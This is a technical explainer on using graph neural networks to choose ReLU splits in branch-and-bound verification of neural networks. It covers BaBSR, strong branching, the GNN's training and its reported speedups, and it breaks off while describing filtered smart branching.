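# Learned graph-neural-network branching for neural network verification

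## Why the choice of neuron decides how long a proof takes

Neural network verification is the task of proving or disproving that a network's output satisfies a property for every input in a given region. Testing cannot settle this, because a region around even one photograph contains far more inputs than anyone could run. Most modern verification programs, or verifiers, split the problem into parts, compute limits on the output in each part, and split again wherever the answer is still open (*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, 2026). Each split usually concerns one neuron, and there may be thousands to choose from. A proof that takes minutes with good choices can run out of time with poor ones. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a second neural network to choose the neuron by imitating a rule that chooses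 well but very slowly.

### The statement to prove

Take a network f that outputs a single number, and a bounded region C of inputs. The verifier must establish that

f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in C.

Many practical questions fit this form. Suppose an image classifier correctly labels a photograph as a cat, and an engineer wants to know whether small changes to the pixels could change the label to "dog". The region C contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a small amount ε. The classifier computes one score per label, so the engineer adds a final layer that subtracts the dog score from the cat score. If the difference stays positive throughout C, no permitted change can make "dog" win. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) shows that extra layers can also encode "and" and "or", so one property can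 require the cat score to beat every other label's score. Lu and Kumar tested only one randomly chosen wrong label per image.

The ReLU, the most common type of artificial neuron, makes the problem hard. It passes its input through when the input is positive ("on") and outputs zero otherwise ("off"). If every ReLU were fixed as on or off, the network would be a linear function, whose minimum is easy to find. But a network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N patterns of on and off (*Learning to Split*, 2025), which is too many to check when the network has thousands of neurons.

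### Branch and bound

Branch and bound is a way to avoid most of those patterns. The verifier starts with the whole region, replaces the ReLUs with something easier to handle, and computes a lower bound on the output. If the bound is zero or more, the proof is complete. A negative bound is inconclusive, because the true minimum may still be positive. The verifier then runs the real network on the input where the simplified version reached its minimum. If the real output is negative, that input is a counterexample and the property is false.

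Otherwise the verifier splits the problem in two and bounds each half. It discards any half whose bound is at least zero and keeps the rest on a list. The version that Bunel and colleagues implemented then takes the subproblem with the lowest bound from the list and repeats the procedure. If the list becomes empty, the property holds.

The simplification comes from Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. It needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the input z of each hidden neuron, which the verifier works out beforehand, layer by layer. If l and u have the same sign, the neuron is always on or always off and needs no simplifying. If l is negative and u positive, the neuron is ambiguous. Ehlers replaced the bent graph of an ambiguous ReLU by the triangle around it, which allows any output r that satisfies

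r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, and r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

All of these constraints are linear, so finding the lowest output becomes a linear program (LP), which standard solvers handle well. But the triangle includes values that the real neuron never produces. At z = 0 a ReLU outputs 0, but the triangle allows anything up to −lu/(u − l). A wide gap between l and u makes the triangle large, which loosens the bounds.

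Splitting on an ambiguous neuron removes its triangle. In one subproblem z is at most 0 and r equals 0, and in the other z is at least 0 and r equals z. Each case is a straight line, so that neuron no longer needs a relaxation. The split can also narrow the limits of neurons in later layers and so shrink their triangles.

### A worked example

Consider a network with two inputs, x and y, each between −1 and 1, and four ReLUs:

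f(x, y) = [r1(x) − r2(x)] + 0.2[r3(y) − r4(y)] + 0.3.

All four neurons apply the same function, so the terms in each bracket cancel. The output is therefore 0.3 everywhere, and the property f ≥ 0 is true. The LP does not capture this cancellation because it gives each neuron its own triangle.

With limits of −1 and 1, the upper edge of each triangle is (z + 1)/2. The LP minimizes the output by making r1 as small and r2 as large as it can. At x = 0 it can set r1 to 0 and r2 to 0.5, so the first bracket falls to −0.5. The second bracket also falls to −0.5 at y = 0, and its weight of 0.2 reduces its contribution to −0.1. The bound is therefore −0.5 − 0.1 + 0.3 = −0.3. The real network outputs 0.3 at (0, 0), which is not a counterexample, so the verifier has to split.

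Suppose the verifier picks r2. When x ≤ 0, r2 is 0 and r1 is at least 0. When x ≥ 0, r2 equals x and r1 is at least x. The first bracket is therefore never negative in either half, so both bounds rise to 0.2 and the proof is done after one split. If the verifier picks r4 instead, only the −0.1 disappears, both bounds stop at −0.2, and each half still needs a split on r2. The verifier then computes seven bounds instead of three. With ten neurons as unhelpful as r4, a verifier that split on all of them first would have 1,024 open subproblems, each still needing a split on r2.

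| Neuron split | Bound in each half | Largest gradient, by size | BaBSR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | −0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| r2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| r3 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| r4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The next part explains the rules behind the last two columns. The rows for r1 and r3 assume that the verifier does not update the partner neuron's limits. A verifier that did would detect that fixing the sign of x settles r2 as well as r1.

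Real networks show the effect too. Bunel and colleagues compared two verifiers on networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Both split the input region itself, which works well when a network has only a handful of inputs. The verifiers differed only in how they chose which side of the region to cut. One always chose the longest side, and the other chose the side with the best estimated gain in the bound. The second needed to examine about a tenth as many subproblems. For image classifiers, which have many more inputs, the same group found splitting on ReLUs more effective.

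### Choosing a neuron before 2020

Two of the earliest verifiers choose splits without estimating how much each would raise the bound. The verifier in *Reluplex* (2017) keeps a trial assignment of values to the neurons and repairs it wherever it breaks a ReLU's rule. It splits on a neuron only after repairing that neuron too many times. Ehlers's verifier, Planet, uses a general-purpose logic solver for the search, and Bunel and colleagues note that it has no rule for ranking the possible splits. Lu and Kumar describe the earliest verifiers as choosing at random, which is a slight simplification.

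Gradients can be used to rank neurons with little computation. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced Neurify, a verifier that computes how strongly the output responds to each ambiguous neuron's input and splits first on the neuron with the largest response. This finds influential neurons, but not necessarily those with a loose relaxation. In the example, r1 and r2 have gradients of equal size, but splitting on r2 finishes the proof, while splitting on r1 may gain nothing.

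BaBSR, the verifier that Bunel and colleagues proposed for image networks, estimates the gain in the bound directly. It begins with a fast formula for a rough lower bound, due to Wong and Kolter, which takes one backward pass through the network. The pass starts with −1 at the output and works back through the weights, giving each neuron a number ν. A positive ν means that raising the neuron's output lowers the network's output. BaBSR then asks which terms of the formula would change if the neuron were fixed on or off, and keeps only those at the neuron itself:

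score = | min(s·ν·b, (s − 1)·ν·b) + h·max(ν, 0) |.

Here b is the neuron's bias, s is u/(u − l), and h is −lu/(u − l), the height of the triangle at z = 0. The second term is large when the triangle is tall and the neuron lowers the output. In the example the biases are zero, so only this term contributes. The score is 0.5 for r2 and 0.1 for r4, exactly the amounts by which splitting on each neuron raises the bound.

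The match is looser in a deeper network because the score doesn't account for changes elsewhere in the network. Its great advantage is that it takes little compute, since a single backward pass scores every ambiguous neuron. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a later rule, filtered smart branching, that still uses these scores to shortlist neurons.

Bunel and colleagues reported where the estimate fails. Splits on the sparsest convolutional layer often did little, so BaBSR leaves that layer until the other scores are small. When all the scores are close to zero, they carry little information, so the authors recommend another method, such as random choice. On a small digit-recognition network, BaBSR clearly beat a commercial mixed-integer solver on easy problems but fell slightly behind on the hardest. The authors suspected that after many splits the scores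 no longer matched the real gains.

BaBSR was still a strong rule for its time. Lu and Kumar gave Neurify two minutes for each of 200 digit-recognition problems that BaBSR had solved within a minute, and Neurify ran out of time on 183. The test favors BaBSR because it includes only problems BaBSR had solved, and the two programs also compute bounds differently, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from the choice of neuron.

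### Strong branching and its cost

Strong branching avoids poor estimates by trying every candidate split, solving the LPs for both halves, and keeping the split that raises the bounds most. Lu and Kumar measure this rise as a fraction of the gap that must be closed to finish the proof. Strong branching looks only one split ahead, so it does not guarantee the smallest possible search, but in practice it is usually among the best methods.

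Testing every ambiguous ReLU before each split takes too long to be practical. Lu and Kumar's main test network, Base, classifies small colour photographs and has 3,172 ReLUs, of which about 1,300 are ambiguous in a typical subproblem. Each ambiguous ReLU requires two LPs, and an LP takes about 1.1 seconds on average, so a single branching decision would take about 2,860 seconds, or 48 minutes. BaBSR completed whole proofs in the "easy" group in under 800 seconds, using several hundred splits on average.

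Strong branching is slow even with fewer candidates. To produce training data, Lu and Kumar ran it on roughly 140 neurons per subproblem, which took about 200 seconds each time. The LPs in those runs must have been somewhat faster, at around 0.7 seconds each, but testing every candidate at that speed would still take half an hour. On their two larger networks, LPs took an average of 4.9 and 9.6 seconds.

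### Learning from the slow rule

Strong branching comes from mixed-integer programming, the study of linear optimization problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers in that field also use branch and bound, and the same dilemma had already arisen there. *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gasse, Ferroni and colleagues, 2019) reports that, on medium-sized set-covering problems, strong branching needed about 171 subproblems and took 411 seconds, while the default rule of the solver SCIP needed 1,741 subproblems but took 60 seconds.

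One solution is to record strong branching's choices and train a fast model to imitate them. *Learning to Branch in Mixed Integer Programming*, published in 2016 by Khalil, Le Bodic and colleagues, trained a new model for each problem. The solver used strong branching for the first 500 subproblems and labeled every variable that scored within 20 percent of the best as good. It then fitted a simple ranking function to 72 hand-designed measurements and their products, and used it for the rest of the search. Compared with a standard fast rule based on each variable's past performance, the learned function needed about 36 percent fewer subproblems. It took about 10 percent longer overall, mostly because of easy problems, but was faster on medium and hard ones.

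Gasse and colleagues trained their model in advance on thousands of problems of one kind and removed much of the hand-designed input. They represented each problem as a graph with variables on one side and constraints on the other, and connected each variable to the constraints it appears in. A graph neural network (GNN), a model that keeps a vector of numbers for each node and updates it from the node's neighbours, then learned to predict the variable that strong branching would pick. On the set-covering problems above, the GNN needed 1,450 subproblems, more than eight times as many as strong branching, but each decision took so much less computation that it finished sooner, in 42 seconds, and also beat SCIP's default.

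Verification could in principle use this method unchanged, because a 0-or-1 variable for each ambiguous ReLU turns the problem into a mixed-integer program, which has a two-sided graph like any other. Lu and Kumar decided against it. They argue that the general graph contains the network's structure but that the model uses it poorly, because it updates all constraints at once with the same parameters. A neural network's bounds depend on the order of its layers, and they expected a model without that order to be harder to train and to make more errors on new verification problems. Their experiments did not include Gasse's model, so they did not test this argument directly.

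## How the graph neural network scores neurons and is trained

Lu and Kumar's GNN scores every ambiguous ReLU in a subproblem, and the verifier splits on the one with the highest score. The GNN's graph has the same structure as the network being verified, so the order of the layers determines the order of its computation.

### From network to graph

The graph has one node for each input, each hidden neuron and the output. A neuron's values before and after the ReLU share a node because together they show how loose the relaxation is at that neuron. Each connection in the network becomes an edge with the same weight. For Base, which takes 32 by 32 pixel images with three colour channels, the graph has about 6,200 nodes, roughly half of them inputs.

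Every node has an embedding, initially 64 zeros, and a short list of features that describe its state in the current subproblem.

| Node | Features |
|---|---|
| Input | Lower and upper limits; value in the LP solution |
| Ambiguous neuron | Intermediate bounds l and u; bias; intercept −lu/(u − l); values before and after the ReLU in the LP solution; dual values |
| Output | Lower and upper bounds; bias; value in the LP solution |

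The intercept, the triangle's height at z = 0, measures how much slack the relaxation adds. The LP solution is the set of values at which the relaxed network reaches its minimum. Each LP constraint has a dual value, which gives the change in that minimum if the constraint is loosened by one unit. The verifier has already solved this LP to bound the subproblem, so these features require no extra solve. The code released with the paper by oval-group, the authors' research group, computes l and u with a fast approximate method and solves the LPs with Gurobi, a commercial solver.

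The LP features make it possible to tell a good split from a useless one in the worked example, where all four ReLUs have the same limits (−1 and 1), bias (0) and intercept (0.5).

| Neuron | LP value before the ReLU | LP value after the ReLU | Dual value of the triangle's upper edge, by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| r3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The LP gives r2 and r4 an output of 0.5 where a real ReLU would output 0, so their triangles lower the bound. Multiplying the dual value by the intercept gives 0.5 for r2 and 0.1 for r4, the same as their BaBSR scores. In deeper networks, the product has the same limit as the BaBSR score, because no feature of a single neuron captures how splitting it affects other neurons' triangles. The GNN has to gather that information from the rest of the graph.

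### The forward and backward sweeps

The GNN updates the embeddings one layer at a time, from the inputs to the output and then back. At the start of the first forward sweep, a small learned network turns each input node's features into its first embedding.

For each ambiguous neuron, another small network converts the features into a vector R of local information. Neurons that are always on or always off get a vector of zeros instead, since they have no triangle. The GNN then adds up the embeddings μ of the previous layer, each multiplied by the weight w of its connection to the neuron:

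E = Σ w·μ.

How much of E should count depends on the neuron's state. A ReLU that is off blocks whatever reaches it, and one that is on lets everything through. An ambiguous ReLU falls in between, so the GNN multiplies E by a gate

α = u/(u − l),

which is the slope of the triangle's upper edge. With limits of −1 and 3 the gate is 0.75, and with limits of −3 and 1 it is 0.25. It is 0 for a neuron that is off and 1 for a neuron that is on. A learned network takes αE together with (1 − α)E and produces a vector N of information from the neighbours. (For neurons that are not ambiguous, both copies use α.) The intercept plays no part in this step. Lu and Kumar left it out for simplicity and thought that including it might improve the results.

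One more learned network combines R and N into the neuron's new embedding. The output node goes through the same procedure without a gate, because it has no ReLU.

The backward sweep repeats these steps from the last hidden layer to the inputs, with each neuron using information from the layer after it. Unlike in the forward sweep, the GNN multiplies the local information by the dual values, so that a loose triangle has more weight where the output bound is sensitive to it. It also divides the sum by the number of connections when the next layer is convolutional, because a neuron near the edge of an image feeds fewer neurons than one in the middle.

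In the worked example, a backward sweep passes the output node's embedding to r1 multiplied by 1, to r2 by −1, to r3 by 0.2 and to r4 by −0.2. The four neurons would therefore have different embeddings even if the GNN had no LP features.

BaBSR's backward pass is similar, but it sends back one number per neuron where the GNN sends 64, and the GNN learns how to transform those numbers through training. *Neural Network Branch-and-Bound for Neural Network Verification* (Jaeckle, Lu and Kumar, 2021), an extended version of the work, also compares the GNN to methods for computing bounds. Those methods pass information forward and backward through the network too, but they use fixed formulas that don't take into account what verification problems have in common.

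A neuron's limits l and u depend on the layers before it, so a forward sweep collects the information needed to judge how loose the relaxation is there. Splitting a neuron mostly affects later layers, where fixing the neuron changes the limits and triangles and, through them, the output bound. A backward sweep brings information about these effects to the neuron that the verifier might split.

A split can also tighten limits in the same layer or in earlier ones. Jaeckle and colleagues expected these changes to be relatively small in an ordinarily trained network and relied on repeated sweeps to account for them. Their test networks were trained specifically for robustness, so this expectation may not hold for them. Neither version of the work tests the GNN with one of the sweeps removed, so how much each sweep contributes is unknown.

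Updating the embeddings in layer order also reduces computation. Each layer uses the embeddings just computed for its neighbouring layer, so a single sweep carries information through the whole network. If all the nodes were updated at once, information would move only one layer per update. Processing one layer at a time also limits memory use.

Lu and Kumar ran two rounds, each with a forward and a backward sweep. A small network then converts each ambiguous neuron's embedding into a single score. The same design could score inputs for splitting, but Lu and Kumar used only ReLU splits in their experiments.

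### Why one model fits networks of different sizes

The GNN applies the same learned functions to every hidden neuron in every layer. The weights of the network being verified are used only as multipliers in the sum E, not as GNN parameters, and E is a vector of 64 numbers however many neighbours a neuron has. A GNN trained on Base can therefore run unchanged on a network with more neurons or more layers.

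The graph neural network can run on larger networks than those it was trained on, but it may not choose neurons well. Larger networks may have patterns of bounds and weights that never came up in training, and only experiments can show whether the learned functions still work on them.

Such models may also be limited in how faithfully they can copy strong branching. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that the simplest kind of GNN cannot represent strong branching's scores for every mixed-integer program, but they also defined a class of programs for which it can approximate them accurately. Their theorem concerns GNNs on general integer programs, so it does not directly cover a design with ordered layers and LP features. The GNN can still be useful without exact scores, as long as it ranks a good neuron first.

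### Measuring and ranking the splits

To train the GNN, Lu and Kumar needed a number for how good each split is. Let l be the negative lower bound of a subproblem, and l1 and l2 the bounds of the two halves after a split. The relative improvement is

m = (min(l1, 0) + min(l2, 0) − 2l)/(−2l).

The denominator is the total gap to close across the two halves. Because of the minimum with 0, improving a half's bound beyond what is needed to prove the property does not increase m. So m is 0 if the split does not improve the bounds and 1 if it proves the property on both halves.

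In the worked example l is −0.3. Splitting on r2 raises both bounds to 0.2, which the formula counts as 0:

m = (0 + 0 + 0.6)/0.6 = 1.

Splitting on r4 raises both to −0.2:

m = (−0.2 − 0.2 + 0.6)/0.6 = 1/3.

For r1 and r3, m is 0. The authors also tried judging a split by its worse half alone and by its better half alone, but the average performed best.

Lu and Kumar trained the GNN to rank neurons rather than predict m for each one, because the verifier only has to choose which neuron to split. A complete ranking would be hard to learn and partly meaningless, because many splits are almost equally good. They therefore sorted the neurons of each subproblem into 10 classes by m and trained the GNN only to score neurons in higher classes above those in lower ones.

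For a neuron j in a higher class than neuron i, the loss is

max(0, 1 − (score of j − score of i)).

This is a hinge loss, which is zero when the better neuron leads by at least 1 and grows linearly as the lead shrinks below 1 or reverses. If the GNN scored r2 at 2.0 and r4 at 1.4, the lead would be 0.6 and the loss 0.4. The pair r1 and r3 adds nothing because both belong to the lowest class. The total loss is the average over all pairs from different classes, plus a small penalty on large parameters.

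This loss weights every such pair equally, which is a weakness because only the top choice affects the proof. It penalises confusing two nearly useless neurons from neighbouring classes as much as confusing the best neuron with the runner-up.

### Producing the training data

All the training data came from Base, the smallest of the three networks. Lu and Kumar took 565 random images and picked a wrong label for each. They then searched for the largest ε at which BaBSR could still prove the property within 800 seconds. A much smaller ε makes the proof trivial, and a larger one may make the property false. BaBSR could solve most of the resulting problems but ran out of time on a few.

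Each training sample consists of one subproblem and the measured m for each of the roughly 140 neurons that strong branching tested there. Some of these neurons had high BaBSR scores, and the rest were picked at random so that the tests covered at least 5 percent of every layer. A neuron that BaBSR underrates can therefore enter the data only by chance. The GNN can still learn to score such neurons highly, but it has fewer examples to learn from.

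The samples also had to cover different stages of a proof, because subproblems change as splits accumulate. For a random quarter of the problems that had not timed out, Lu and Kumar ran the entire proof with strong branching and recorded samples throughout. For the others, they used a fast rule to make a random number of splits, from 0 to 10, and then used strong branching once to record a sample. They repeated this until they had at least 20 samples or the proof ended.

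This produced 17,958 samples from 430 problems for training and 5,923 from the remaining problems for validation. At about 200 seconds each, the 23,881 samples would have taken about 1,300 processor-hours. But Jaeckle and colleagues report that the same procedure took less than 24 hours on 10 CPUs, which allows at most 36 seconds per sample. Both figures could be right if each CPU had several cores working in parallel, or if only the slower samples typically took 200 seconds.

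Training itself was quick by comparison. Each pass through the data took less than 400 seconds, and the GNN converged within 60 passes, or under seven hours. The authors tried only a few settings and believed better ones could be found.

The trained GNN made a correct choice in 85.8 percent of the training samples and 83.1 percent of the validation samples. The small difference suggests that it had not just memorized its training problems, though both sets came from the same network. Lu and Kumar counted a choice as correct if its m was above 0.9, since several neurons often do about equally well. Taken literally, this is a surprisingly high threshold, because a split that meets it closes more than nine-tenths of the gap on average. If most subproblems offered such a split, it is hard to see why proofs would need hundreds of them. Lu and Kumar may have measured m relative to the best split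 in each subproblem, but they don't describe doing so.

The trained model also depends on the method used to compute the bounds. A different method gives different values of m and may not produce the same LP features. When Jaeckle and colleagues replaced the LP solver with a learned bounding method, they trained a new branching GNN. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) also reports retraining the GNN for another bounding algorithm, and describes the large resources needed for training as a drawback of the approach. One model can therefore work on networks of several sizes, but changing the bounding method may require repeating much of the training.

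### What happens when the GNN chooses badly

A bad choice of neuron slows verification but cannot make a proof wrong. The two halves of the split cover every case whichever neuron the GNN picks, and the GNN has no part in computing their bounds or checking counterexamples. Even if the GNN's parameters were random, any answer the verifier returned before the time limit would be correct.

Bad choices can waste considerable time because they tend to repeat. A useless split produces two subproblems almost identical to the original, so the GNN receives nearly the same features and is likely to make a similarly poor choice in each. Three levels of useless splits leave eight subproblems, each about as hard as the original. Jaeckle and colleagues expected such repetition mainly after splits in later layers, which leave most of the features unchanged. They also observed that a few poor choices early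 or midway through a proof could greatly increase the total number of splits, while mistakes near the end mattered less.

Lu and Kumar therefore added a fail-safe. After each split the verifier computes m, which takes almost no extra work because it needs the bounds of both halves anyway. If m is below 0.2, the verifier also uses BaBSR to choose a neuron, solves two more LPs to compute m for that split, and keeps the split with the higher m. Even when BaBSR's choice is only moderately good, it usually changes the subproblems enough for the GNN to choose well again at the next step.

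The threshold of 0.2 is low, because the average m over any finished proof must be above one half. A proof with S splits creates 2S halves and eventually discards S + 1 of them, and each discarded half has closed its entire gap. A proof may still need some splits below 0.2 before the easy ones become available.

The fail-safe also provides new training examples during a proof. When BaBSR's neuron turns out better than the GNN's, the GNN should have given it a higher score. Lu and Kumar used these examples to adjust the model to the current problem, which is known as online learning. The loss is the score of the GNN's choice minus the score of BaBSR's choice, plus an extra term when BaBSR's m is higher by more than a set margin. They update the GNN with one small step to reduce this loss, but only after it has made the same failed choice at least twice.

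The extra term was meant to strengthen the correction after a large mistake, but as printed it has no effect on the update. It depends only on the two values of m, which come from the LPs and do not change with the GNN's parameters, so its gradient is zero. Multiplying the difference in scores by the size of the mistake would have had the intended effect.

Later work by the same group kept the fail-safe but dropped online learning for branching. Jaeckle and colleagues leave it out of their description of the method, and *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* omits it because its effect had been modest.

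## The reported speedups and where they carry over

The GNN roughly halved both the time and the number of splits a proof needed compared with BaBSR on Base, the network that supplied its training data. Lu and Kumar reported this in 2019 and repeated the claim in their 2020 ICLR abstract. The reductions persisted on harder problems and were slightly smaller on two larger networks, but the same GNN failed on a different set of images.

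### How the tests worked

The main experiment uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories. As in the training data, each problem combines a photograph, one wrong label and a value of ε that the authors chose by running BaBSR.

Lu's doctoral thesis, *Towards Robust Neural Networks* (2021), describes the search for ε. Robust training had aimed to keep each network's label fixed under pixel changes up to a set size, and the search started from that size. It ran BaBSR at successive values of ε, narrowing the range each time, with a limit of one hour per run on Base. Lu kept only problems on which BaBSR either proved the property or ran out of time.

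None of the test problems had a known counterexample, so the results measure how fast each method proves true properties. They give little information about speed on false properties, because a verifier can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, and the splits that find one quickly may not be the ones that finish a proof quickly.

The search produced 1,666 problems on Base. Lu and Kumar labeled a problem easy if BaBSR solved it within 800 seconds (467 problems), medium if BaBSR took between 800 and 2,400 seconds (773), and hard otherwise (426).

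Three of the four methods compared, BaBSR, the GNN and GNN-online (the GNN with online learning), are the same program except for how they choose the neuron to branch on. They compute bounds in the same way and solve the same kind of LP, so differences in speed between them come from that choice. The fourth method, MIPplanet, is an outside baseline that writes the whole problem as a mixed-integer program and uses Gurobi to search for a solution.

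Lu compared the learned method with only two hand-designed ones, BaBSR and MIPplanet, chosen after testing seven methods on a small digit-recognition network. BaBSR was well ahead in that test, and Lu kept MIPplanet because it had done reasonably well on several kinds of problem. To check that MIPplanet was not a weak baseline, Lu also ran it against a newer mixed-integer method on 100 random problems from the Base set. MIPplanet averaged 1,732 seconds, compared with 2,737 for the newer method, and was faster on 78 of the 100 problems.

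### Results on Base

| Group | Problems | BaBSR mean time (s) | GNN mean time (s) | Reduction in time | Reduction in branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 467 | 546 | 273 | 50% | 51% |
| Medium | 773 | 1,370 | 592 | 57% | 58% |
| Hard | 426 | 3,128 | about 1,575 | 49.6% | 60% |

Jaeckle and colleagues report a mean time of 1,588 seconds for BaBSR and 753 seconds for the GNN across all three groups, a reduction of 53 percent. Online learning gave a further gain, which Lu calls small but significant.

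The medium and hard rows test what Lu and Kumar call horizontal transferability, which is whether a model trained on easy problems still works on harder ones. The training problems came from the same 800-second range as the easy group, and most training samples came from the first few splits of a proof. Proofs in the hard group run much longer, so the GNN had to judge subproblems with many more neurons already fixed than it had usually seen in training. It kept its advantage on these problems. However, "harder" here means only that BaBSR took longer, since the network is the same and the photographs come from the same collection.

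These averages leave out training time, which BaBSR does not need. The GNN saved about 835 seconds per problem, or some 390 hours over the whole Base set. Labeling the training data took about 1,300 processor-hours by one estimate and at most 240 by another. The GNN would have to verify about 5,600 problems like these to save as much time as the labeling took by the higher estimate, or about 1,000 by the lower. Someone with a few dozen properties to check would have been better off with BaBSR, unless a GNN trained by somebody else suited the network.

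### Selecting the problems with BaBSR

The comparison is not quite neutral because BaBSR's own running time determined which problems entered the test and which group they joined. For example, two equally good methods might each take either 1,000 or 3,000 seconds on a problem, with equal probability and independently of each other. If a test includes only the problems on which the first method took 3,000 seconds, the second still averages 2,000 seconds on them, so it appears to take a third less time.

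Something like this probably happened in the hard group. It includes only problems on which BaBSR took more than 2,400 seconds, regardless of how long the other methods took. MIPplanet was slower than BaBSR on the easy and medium groups but had a lower mean time on the hard one, which is the pattern this kind of selection produces. The hard row alone is therefore weak evidence that the GNN is better.

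The easy row is more convincing because the GNN took half the time even though the 800-second ceiling favors BaBSR by removing the problems on which it happened to do badly. Sorting the problems into groups also doesn't affect the pooled means, where the reduction is 53 percent. However, the original search for ε placed each problem near the limit of what BaBSR could manage. A rival with different weaknesses would find some of those problems easier, so the true saving may be smaller than reported, though we can't calculate by how much from these results. Choosing ε without running either method would have avoided this bias.

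The order of the runs is a smaller concern. According to the instructions in oval-group's *GNN branching*, the code released with the paper, the authors ran each method on all the problems before starting the next, so a change in the machine's load could have affected one method's times more than another's. Load could not affect the number of branches in a finished proof, and on the easy and medium groups that number fell by almost exactly as much as the time. The release includes the test problems and the earlier results, so other groups can rerun the comparison.

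### Larger networks

Lu and Kumar then ran the GNN trained on Base, without retraining it, on two other networks, Wide and Deep. They call this vertical transferability. Base has two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. Wide has the same layers with twice as many channels in each convolution, and Deep has four convolutional layers instead of two. Lu and Kumar doubled the time limit to two hours because each LP takes much longer on Wide and Deep.

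| Network | Problems | Reduction in time | Reduction in branches | GNN timeouts | BaBSR timeouts (Lu and Kumar) | BaBSR timeouts (Jaeckle and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 300 | 43% | 54% | 12.7% | 0% | 20.1% |
| Deep | 250 | 43% | 50% | 4.8% | 0% | 9.2% |

The two columns of BaBSR timeouts cannot both be right. If BaBSR finished every problem, the GNN was faster on average but failed on dozens of problems that BaBSR could solve. With the later figures, the GNN was faster on average and also finished more problems, leaving 12 unfinished on Deep compared with BaBSR's 23.

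Lu's thesis states that the selection procedure kept problems on which BaBSR ran out of time, so the procedure does not explain BaBSR's zero timeouts in the first table. An appendix to Lu and Kumar's paper also reports that BaBSR timed out on 11.1 percent of problems drawn at random from the same sets. Jaeckle and colleagues repeat the original mean times and change only BaBSR's timeouts, which suggests that they corrected a mistake in the first table and makes their figures more believable.

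On both networks, and in the hard group on Base, the time fell by a smaller proportion than the number of branches did. If the averages for time and branches cover the same problems, the GNN took about a quarter longer per branch than BaBSR on Wide. The fail-safe probably explains part of this, because it solves two more LPs whenever it also tries BaBSR's choice. Runs that hit the time limit may explain some of the rest, since they can raise the mean time without contributing a complete branch count.

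The larger networks, Wide and Deep, have only about twice as many ReLUs as Base (6,244 and 6,756). They classify the same photographs as Base, went through the same kind of robust training, and end in the same two small fully connected layers. Lu explains that solving the LPs takes too long to use much larger networks, because too few splits would fit within the time limit to compare the branching rules. The experiment shows that one GNN can work on closely related networks of moderately different size. It did not include a network ten times larger, or one with ordinary training.

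### Where the saving comes from

The GNN processes the whole graph before every split, but this added at most a few percent to the time each split took. One GNN decision took between 0.02 and 0.08 seconds, depending on the network. Each split also requires solving two LPs, which took between 1.1 and 9.6 seconds each.

The GNN's decision time is small relative to the bounding time because the bounds are slow to compute. When each LP takes seconds, a rule that spends a tenth of a second per decision can save time overall even if it avoids only one split in twenty. If bounding took only a few hundredths of a second per subproblem, the GNN's decisions would take up a large share of the running time, and a faster rule could finish first even if it needed more splits.

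Lu and Kumar also measured how often the fail-safe replaced the GNN's choice with BaBSR's. On average it did so in 3.6 to 6.6 percent of decisions, depending on the test set, so it cannot account for most of the gain. On one property, however, it replaced the GNN's choice in up to 65 percent of decisions, so BaBSR's hand-designed rule made most of the choices in that proof. A user cannot tell in advance which properties will lead to so many replacements.

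These percentages also understate how often the fail-safe ran, because they leave out the times when the verifier tried BaBSR's neuron but kept the GNN's.

Another check removed the features that come from the LP solution, leaving the GNN with the intermediate bounds, biases and network structure. It did worse without them but still beat BaBSR. BaBSR's score uses much the same information, so the GNN must have learned a better way of combining it. A GNN like this might also work with faster bounding methods that don't solve LPs and so can't supply the missing features, though it would need retraining and would lose some accuracy.

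### Handwritten digits

A repeat of the experiment on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, used a GNN trained on digit problems. It again covered three networks, with 1,226, 4,804 and 5,196 ReLUs, and 100 problems for each. Problems were selected as before, with BaBSR limited to half an hour on the smallest network and an hour on the other two. Lu did not divide them by difficulty because MNIST is too simple for this to be informative.

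MIPplanet, the outside baseline, beat the GNN on the smallest network, averaging 411 seconds against 623. A general solver such as Gurobi has many tools besides branching, including methods for simplifying the problem before the search and for adding constraints that tighten the bounds. On a network with about 1,200 ReLUs, these tools seem to have helped more than choosing good neurons to branch on. The GNN halved BaBSR's time on CIFAR-10, so it is the better branching rule for that verifier, but the verifier is not the best tool for every network.

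Lu and Kumar then tested whether the GNN needed any training on digit problems. They ran the CIFAR-10-trained model on 20 MNIST properties, and it lost to BaBSR on all 20. The sample is small, but a method as good as BaBSR would lose 20 times in a row only about once in a million trials.

The model can run on a digit network, but it was trained only on the ranges of feature values that occur on Base, and those ranges can change with the images, the trained weights and the value of ε. An intercept that indicates a loose triangle on one network may be ordinary on another. According to Lu's thesis, the data distribution, the features and the bounding method should all stay the same when a trained model is reused on a new network. Wide and Deep met all three conditions, but the digit networks had a different data distribution. BaBSR needs no training data, so this restriction doesn't apply to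 it.

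## How later branching rules compare

In 2021 Kumar, Alessandro De Palma, Rudy Bunel and four others presented filtered smart branching (FSB) in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*. FSB needs no training and did slightly better than the GNN. Faster ways of computing bounds arrived at about the same time and shortened proofs far more than the choice of branching rule did.

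### How FSB chooses a neuron

FSB is strong branching on a small scale: it tries a handful of splits and keeps the best. To pick the handful, it runs the same backward pass as BaBSR and gives every ambiguous neuron two scores. The first is BaBSR's score with one change. BaBSR estimates the gain in each half of a split and keeps the smaller estimate, while FSB's formula keeps the larger:

score = | max(s·ν·b, (s − 1)·ν·b) + h·max(ν, 0) |.

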